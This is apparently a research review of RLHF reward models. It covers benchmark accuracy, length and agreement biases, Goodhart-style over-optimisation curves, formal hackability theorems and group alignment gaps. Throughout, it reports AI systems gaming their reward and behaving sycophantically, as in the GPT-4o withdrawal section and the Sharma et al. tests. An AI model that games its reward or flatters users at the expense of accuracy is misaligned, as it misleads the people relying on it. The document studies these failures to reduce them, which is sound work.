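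Two ratios describe how much a reward model must extrapolate. Context coverage, κ, is the share of possible prompts for which developers collected feedback. For those prompts, output coverage, ρ, is the share of possible outputs that people rated. Both are tiny, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different sequences of 100 tokens, while developers usually collect thousands to millions of examples of feedback, according to Chaudhari and colleagues.

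Suppose that in every labelled pair of laundry replies about stains, the winning reply recommends cold water and the losing one recommends heat. A reward model could fit these labels equally well by learning which treatment suits each fabric and stain, or by learning that cold is good and heat is bad. But a common way to remove candle wax from linen is to press it with a warm iron through paper, and the simpler rule would give that advice a low score. A few labels about wax might expose this error, but another thousand about wine would not.

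The coverage ratios cannot show how often such errors occur. Most of the 10^450 sequences are gibberish that no chatbot would write, and a reward model starts from a language model already trained on plenty of text about wax and linen. Chaudhari and colleagues recognise that accuracy depends both on coverage and on how well the reward model generalises. Their analysis shows why a model that fits the labels perfectly can still make errors, but the size of the problem has to be measured.

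### Accuracy on new outputs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model had to give the highest score to the one correct reply out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best one averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% at spotting off-topic replies and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u".

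These questions have answers that researchers can check, so the test reveals little about differences in taste. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests those differences directly. Language models wrote four replies to the same request in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each reply that made it the most suitable. For instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 69.97% when choosing between two replies and 49.27% when choosing among four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2 but only about 49% when choosing among four replies.

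Each prompt indicates what the user wants, so hidden context can't explain these errors. The reward models failed to use information they had, which is closer to misgeneralisation. The result also suggests that adding a description of the user to the prompt may not be enough to accommodate diverse preferences. However, some of the errors may come from the benchmark, because language models wrote and filtered the material and people inspected only a 20% sample.

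A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better chatbot. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, they found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen replies. In PPO training, however, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, while some of the higher-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient.

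### Length and other shortcuts

An overall accuracy figure can hide systematic errors. The best-known is a preference for longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words, padded versions of those answers of about 480 words, and wrong answers of about 180 words. One older model responded to the length of the answer and not to the mathematics. It did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded.

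Several newer reward models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, after their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. The usual criticism that reward models favour long answers therefore no longer applies to some of the strongest models, though length still distorts their scores.

Other shortcuts were more consistent. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same answers with a hedge. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise answer, the model favoured the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

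Some of this bias comes from evaluators' own preferences rather than from misgeneralisation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer replies are overrepresented among the preferred replies in preference data, so a reward model that favours length may be copying its evaluators accurately. To separate the two causes, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of replies that differed in a single feature. The mismatch exceeded 50% for vague replies and for jargon, both of which the reward models favoured far more than people did. It was only about 15% for structured formatting, so people largely share that preference.

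Fein and colleagues reduced some biases in reward models without retraining. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated padded answers from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed a score. This narrowed the score gap between long and short answers and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections worked for hedging and for the order of answer options. The method failed for bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right.

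Correcting one shortcut can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods for reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where evaluators wanted a longer reply. It identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features that a length correction is most likely to affect, so a developer who makes one should measure both again.

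## How a trained model exploits the reward

A reward model's errors do limited harm while it only ranks existing replies. They matter more in training, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including replies that the reward model overrates. A policy *exploits* its reward when its score rises because of these errors rather than because its outputs improve. As with the robot hand, this requires no intention to fool anyone. Suppose a reward model overvalues length, and training raises the average score of a chatbot's laundry advice by 3 points. If a careful expert would judge the new replies only 1 point better, the other 2 points come from exploitation.

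A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. For example, if cold water was right for every stain in training, the policy might recommend it even for candle wax. Users who get around a model's safeguards with carefully worded prompts are exploiting the finished model, regardless of the reward its developers used.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Exploitation is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers had often seen this with reward models but had rarely measured it, because tracking the true quality of replies throughout training takes a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They called it the "gold" model because they treated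 its scores as the truth.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, an unchanged policy writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

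With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the starting policy and the optimised one. The true reward R, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a describes how much optimisation helps at first and b how quickly the benefit wears off. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward under best-of-n selection is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10. At that point the chosen replies are no better than the starting policy's average, although their proxy scores are the highest yet.

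These values of d only illustrate the shape of the curve. The KL distance for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 replies, or a d of about 3.2, so the declines they saw came earlier than in the example. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, so its fit at 60,000 tested it on data that had not been used to choose it.

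For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 2.7 and reaches zero at 7.4. Gao and colleagues found the formula for the true reward by trying several, and it can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer barely beat chance. The larger policy did not over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to peak earlier. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

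### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues explain the curves using four versions of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the *regressional* version, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so selecting replies with high scores also selects for lucky noise. If the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 2 points above average in true reward. But the true reward still rises with the proxy score, so this noise can't explain a decline.

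Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the *extremal* version, in which optimisation leads to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, where answers ran to perhaps 300 words. A reward model that learned that longer is better will then score a 2,000-word answer too highly, and optimisation eventually produces one. They had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

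In the *causal* version, length predicts quality because informative answers are both longer and better, but padding an answer adds length without adding information. The *adversarial* version requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

Their setup also leaves out human error. The gold model's labels were true by definition, but human labels can differ from what people want. A policy trained on human labels can exploit the evaluators' mistakes as well as the proxy's, as happened when evaluators were misled in Wen and colleagues' study. The curves may therefore understate the problem in practice.

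### What more data and a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They proved that, if the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed, no method can gain more than

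σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL distance the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, limits the gain. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy adds nothing to the bound and risks over-optimisation.

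In the experiments, the highest true reward grew slowly, in line with √(log M), which rose by only 40% as the amount of data, M, went from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% when a third of the labels were flipped at random in a realistic way. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and instead of training policies they selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written.

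Their rule for developers is to let K grow with log(pM), so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 more units of KL distance. But nobody can measure p for a real chatbot, and the researchers call it a stylised quantity, so developers still have to find the stopping point by testing.

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation, but strengthening it did not raise the peak true reward in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, which had the same effect as ending training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy's score without raising the true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

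Distance is also a crude guide to harm. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can change a great deal in ways that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. The mathematics of the penalty shows why it can't tell good changes from bad ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, which is

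π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

As before, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each reply's probability under π_ref by a factor that depends only on the reply's score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the reward model overrates a reply, a finite penalty makes the resulting error smaller, but the reply still gets too much probability.

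Other defences change the reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite research showing that combining several reward models and scoring unfamiliar replies cautiously can both reduce the damage. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the true reward under reinforcement learning. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain from a single round had fallen to zero by d = 7.4, whereas four rounds would leave a gain of 5.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. The extra rounds do not reduce regressional noise.

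### Sycophancy in deployed assistants

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is the best-documented form of exploitation in chatbots. RLHF rewards it if evaluators or reward models favour agreement. In 2023 Casper and colleagues reported that sycophancy also occurs in models with no feedback training, that RLHF had not eliminated it and sometimes made it worse, and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to it.

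The first broad evidence came that October, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, they often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was the most affected. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

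To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, and used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Each feature had a modest effect, changing the chance that a reply was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. In the same data, people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

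They then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed each one with replies that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe. The researchers picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

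Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, although sycophancy was already present when that stage began. If the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, training should have removed it, but sycophancy remained. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are probably part of the cause, which is a weaker claim than saying that RLHF creates sycophancy.

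### When RLHF amplifies it

Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF would make sycophancy worse. Suppose a user writes, "Bleach will get red wine out of wool, won't it?" The starting policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction, and the penalty weight β is 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, which raises agreement to 54%. If every correction scores 1 point more instead, agreement falls to 14%. RLHF with the same penalty can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies score higher.

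Real replies vary in score. When optimisation is weak, agreement with false claims increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. When it is strong, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. If the starting policy almost never agrees with a false claim, there is almost nothing for training to amplify.

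The average scores in turn depend on evaluators' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they depend on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correction, which can favour one type of reply even when the other wins most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, unusually clear correction only 1% of the time. The first nine comparisons contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and weak optimisation will favour correction. A few corrections that evaluators overwhelmingly prefer can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement across most comparisons.

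Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made a separate model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. The experiments used artificial prompts, so the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for ordinary conversations.

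The proposed remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In theory, this stops the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained policy. Developers would need an automatic detector of agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes instead.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, doubt that evaluators' taste for agreement explains much. The researchers, mostly at Meta, object that agreement is often the right response, so they count it as sycophantic only where the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They had a language model grade replies in three sets of human preference data and calculated how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

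| User's claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it almost disappears in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes the Anthropic data fairly well, but not Chatbot Arena, where the gap was widest for invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, ordinary users vote on replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people judging replies to their own prompts would reward agreement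 more, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The comparison is consistent with this, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

Even a preference for justified agreement could do harm if the policy learned from it to agree in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this but did not train any model on the human labels to test it.

The researchers trained a small model on ratings from an AI judge, which followed rubrics that either promoted or discouraged a value such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, models trained to promote the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to discourage it. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. One rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong, so a developer can build in sycophancy without human evaluators. The researchers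 tested 20 values that they had picked because the values seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Such large differences between commercial assistants suggest that developers have considerable control over sycophancy. However, the test used synthetic users, so the exact rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

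### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

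OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the company thought they had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had written that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

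OpenAI's account fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, including their conjecture, because the people who rate ChatGPT's replies also wrote the prompts. But OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so only the company's judgement supports its claim about the thumbs signal's contribution. The account is also evidence against the view that feedback training always makes models sycophantic, because OpenAI says another reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update diluted that signal.

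The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. That trial measured approval through signals such as thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It has since said that it will add such a test and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good.

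### Loss of diversity

Optimisation also narrows the range of a model's outputs, and can do so even when the reward is accurate. Suppose two replies are equally likely before training, and one scores a tenth of a point higher. Evaluators would prefer it only 52.5% of the time, but at a β of 0.02, the upper end of the range reported for InstructGPT, the optimal policy produces it 99.3% of the time. Real training stops short of that optimum but moves towards it. The loss of variety may not matter for factual questions, but for stories, or questions on which people reasonably differ, the model comes to repeat one answer where it used to give several. Casper and colleagues count this loss of variety among the tractable problems.

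### Whether exploitation is inevitable

Casper and colleagues hold that reward hacking is always possible with an imperfect reward, and no learned reward is perfect. Theorems on "unhackable" rewards make a similar claim precise under strong assumptions. Ulurmak and Kurban's survey of 373 studies, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), treats the gap between a proxy and its target as something to measure in each case. In their account, optimisation can expose such a gap, and its size depends on the task, data and training. Sycophancy, for example, varies with all three.

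The two positions are compatible, because a failure can always be possible and still be rare or small. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so a developer who stops early enough keeps most of the benefit of an imperfect reward. The proof by Aouad and colleagues includes an imperfect reward that is safe on average, an ideal proxy that scores each reply at its expected true reward given the available comparisons. Optimising against this proxy never makes the true reward fall short of the predicted one on average, and the gains level off once the information in the comparisons is used up. To be equally safe, a real reward model would need perfectly calibrated scores for every reply the policy might write, including kinds that no evaluator has rated.

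Ulurmak and Kurban also ask for more evidence before anyone names a cause. They describe the four versions of Goodhart's law as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", since different mechanisms can produce the same symptom. By this standard, Gao and colleagues' extremal explanation is still a hypothesis, because they reached it mainly by ruling out simple noise and did not test whether the proxies failed specifically on unfamiliar replies.

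Measuring the gap requires an independent way to judge the target. Gao and colleagues had one only because they had defined the gold model's scores as the truth. OpenAI's user trial had no such standard. Research practice is often weak here too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even when a careful measurement finds a small gap, it is good evidence only about the failures researchers tested for.

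## Proofs that RLHF must fail, and what they assume

Casper and colleagues argue informally that optimisation can always exploit an imperfect reward. Other researchers have tried to prove this and related claims. The relevance of their proofs to RLHF depends on how well real training fits the assumptions.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can optimise a proxy with no risk of lowering the true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

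J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. The robot must either clean a room or leave it. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 point each, is then unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy reward gains the owner at least 1 point in those rooms and loses at most 1 in the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points to the owner.

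Even the better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, so its proxy reward and true reward both average 0.6 points a day. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. Its proxy reward is lower, at 0.5, but its true reward is higher, at 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If developers consider all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so each reward function increases fastest in a fixed direction. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in policy raises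 one and lowers the other.

The result holds for any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small variations of it. It therefore still applies when we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. For any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists. A developer choosing between ten saved versions of a chatbot has a finite set, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the developer's reward model is one of the unhackable proxies.

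The formal assumptions fit RLHF fairly well. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, which a fixed vocabulary and a length limit provide. They also assume that policies can choose actions at random, as language models do when they sample words. Their definition fits less well, because it counts any two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". They point out that a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is often harmless. For example, solving climate change would earn a dishwashing agent a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but the agent is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes.

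They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable follows from the theorem, but the claim that they cannot be safely optimized needs evidence about what training does. They also say that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a milder definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs only if optimisation leaves the true reward lower than under that base policy. In one test case, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers, and a policy that hacks the reward does worse than typical human driving.

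Much of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured counts as hacking under one definition but not the other. In the earlier best-of-n example, the true reward peaks at a distance of 5 and returns to its starting level at 10. Between those points, further optimisation lowers the true reward, which is enough to make the proxy hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. By the milder definition, hacking starts only beyond 10. The milder definition also makes guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, in its setting, the best policy for the learned proxy is never worse than the reference policy.

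### Proxies that leave something out

Hackability doesn't determine the size of the loss, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the loss can be unlimited when a proxy omits something people value. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, but the proxy given to a robot includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot could otherwise divert more resources from it.

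They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table applies these rules to an illustrative starting point, on the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

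| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, then leaves the designers worse off than when they started. The loss in this case is modest because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The theorem that utility can fall without limit assumes that an omitted attribute can become bad enough. It also assumes that trade-offs grow steadily worse, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The proxy must also stay fixed while the robot optimises it as far as possible.

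A reward model is not an explicit list of attributes, and evaluators see the whole of a short reply, so the nearest equivalent in RLHF to an omitted attribute is an effect they cannot see when they compare replies, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot over several months. The theorem is a good reason to worry about such effects under prolonged optimisation. But developers stop training early, penalise distance from the starting model and sometimes retrain the reward model, and each of these practices violates one of the theorem's conditions.

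Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend breaking these assumptions. If the robot leaves all omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy tracks true utility exactly, though they admit that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The person can also update the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources spent on them. At the start of the example, those are revenue and engagement, so the proxy is good. By the midway point, improving any of the four attributes adds the same utility for the resources spent, and the designers should stop.

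This solution works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond, does not interfere with the updates and does not waste resources. If the robot could damage omitted attributes for almost no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately. The person must also notice when an omitted attribute is getting worse, which is difficult if evaluators have limited information.

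A proxy can also do great damage without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards the real one. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then wait a long time. Staying at the instrumental goal earns an average proxy reward of M/20 per step. If a full cycle took 100 steps, pursuing the real goal would earn about M/100 per step, so the agent would never finish the task. This proves that a slight error can be disastrous in some environment, but not that learned rewards commonly contain such errors.

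### One reward for opposed groups

The theorems so far assume that there is a single true reward. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead divide the population into groups, each with its own reward function. They prove that a policy trained on everyone's pooled labels falls short for a group with distinctive preferences. They measure this shortfall, the *alignment gap*, against a policy trained for that group alone, using the group's own reward and including the KL penalty:

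alignment gap ≥ c · ε · (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The constant c depends on the strength of the KL penalty and the features the reward model uses to compute its scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features, and perfect optimisation.

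Suppose 80% of users prefer a detailed reply about the wine stain, 20% prefer a short one, and each group chooses its preferred kind 90% of the time. The detailed reply then wins 74% of the pooled comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so its score in the reward model is 1.05 higher. If the starting policy writes each kind half the time and β is 1, the best policy for the pooled reward writes the detailed reply 74% of the time, while the majority's ideal is 90% and the minority's is 10%. The alignment gap is 0.10 points for the majority and 1.16 for the minority. If β is 0.1 instead, the policy writes the detailed reply more than 99.9% of the time.

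The word "impossibility" in the theorem's name can mislead, because no single policy can match both groups' ideals. If the two groups were equally large, the policy would write each reply half the time, and both groups would have a gap of 0.51. Chakraborty and colleagues propose to fit a reward for each group and train one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In this example, their method would also produce the even split if both groups' scores shared the same zero point. Comparisons alone cannot determine that zero point. The minority would gain, but neither group's gap would disappear. Only separate policies, or a prompt that reveals what the user wants, would remove both gaps.

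The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Chakraborty and colleagues thank two readers for finding a bug in an earlier proof of the lemma behind the theorem. The proof sketch also uses the squared difference between rewards, which on its own would support a bound proportional to the square of ε(1 − η). When groups differ only slightly, this bound is much smaller than the one the theorem states.

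In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated labels favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy text, which satisfied only the majority. The proposed method produced text that was both positive and short. It could satisfy the minority with little loss to the majority because the two preferences do not conflict.

A larger experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing users who had different preferences. The table shows how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original one on each group's criteria:

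| Training data or method | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Reward for each group, worst-off first | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had already happened at a ratio of 2:1. The proposed method raised the minority's win rate without visibly hurting the majority. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Simulated users are also more uniform than real groups.

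RLHF looks better when judged by average welfare than by each group's shortfall. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility a policy could achieve and the average utility a method delivers. An earlier analysis found that RLHF's distortion could grow exponentially when users differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* shows that, for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, this growth arises when the replies people compared differ from those the reference model tends to write, and "is not a fundamental property of the algorithm". Developers can reduce that mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own replies. This result does not contradict the one by Chakraborty and colleagues, because a good average can still leave a minority with a large shortfall.

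### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo and colleagues make the broadest claim, in *Position* (2025), a paper for a NeurIPS workshop. Their "alignment trilemma" states that no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

- ε-representativeness: the system's estimate of how well a policy serves people is within ε of the population average.
- Polynomial tractability: the samples and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial.
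- δ-robustness: adversarial inputs and changed conditions cause no more than a small amount of failure, set by δ.

They claim that achieving both representativeness and robustness for a global population, with ε at most 0.01 and δ at most 0.001, requires at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context. They estimate this at between 10^16 and 10^51 operations. They also say that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples from homogeneous groups of evaluators, while true global representation would need 10 million to 100 million.

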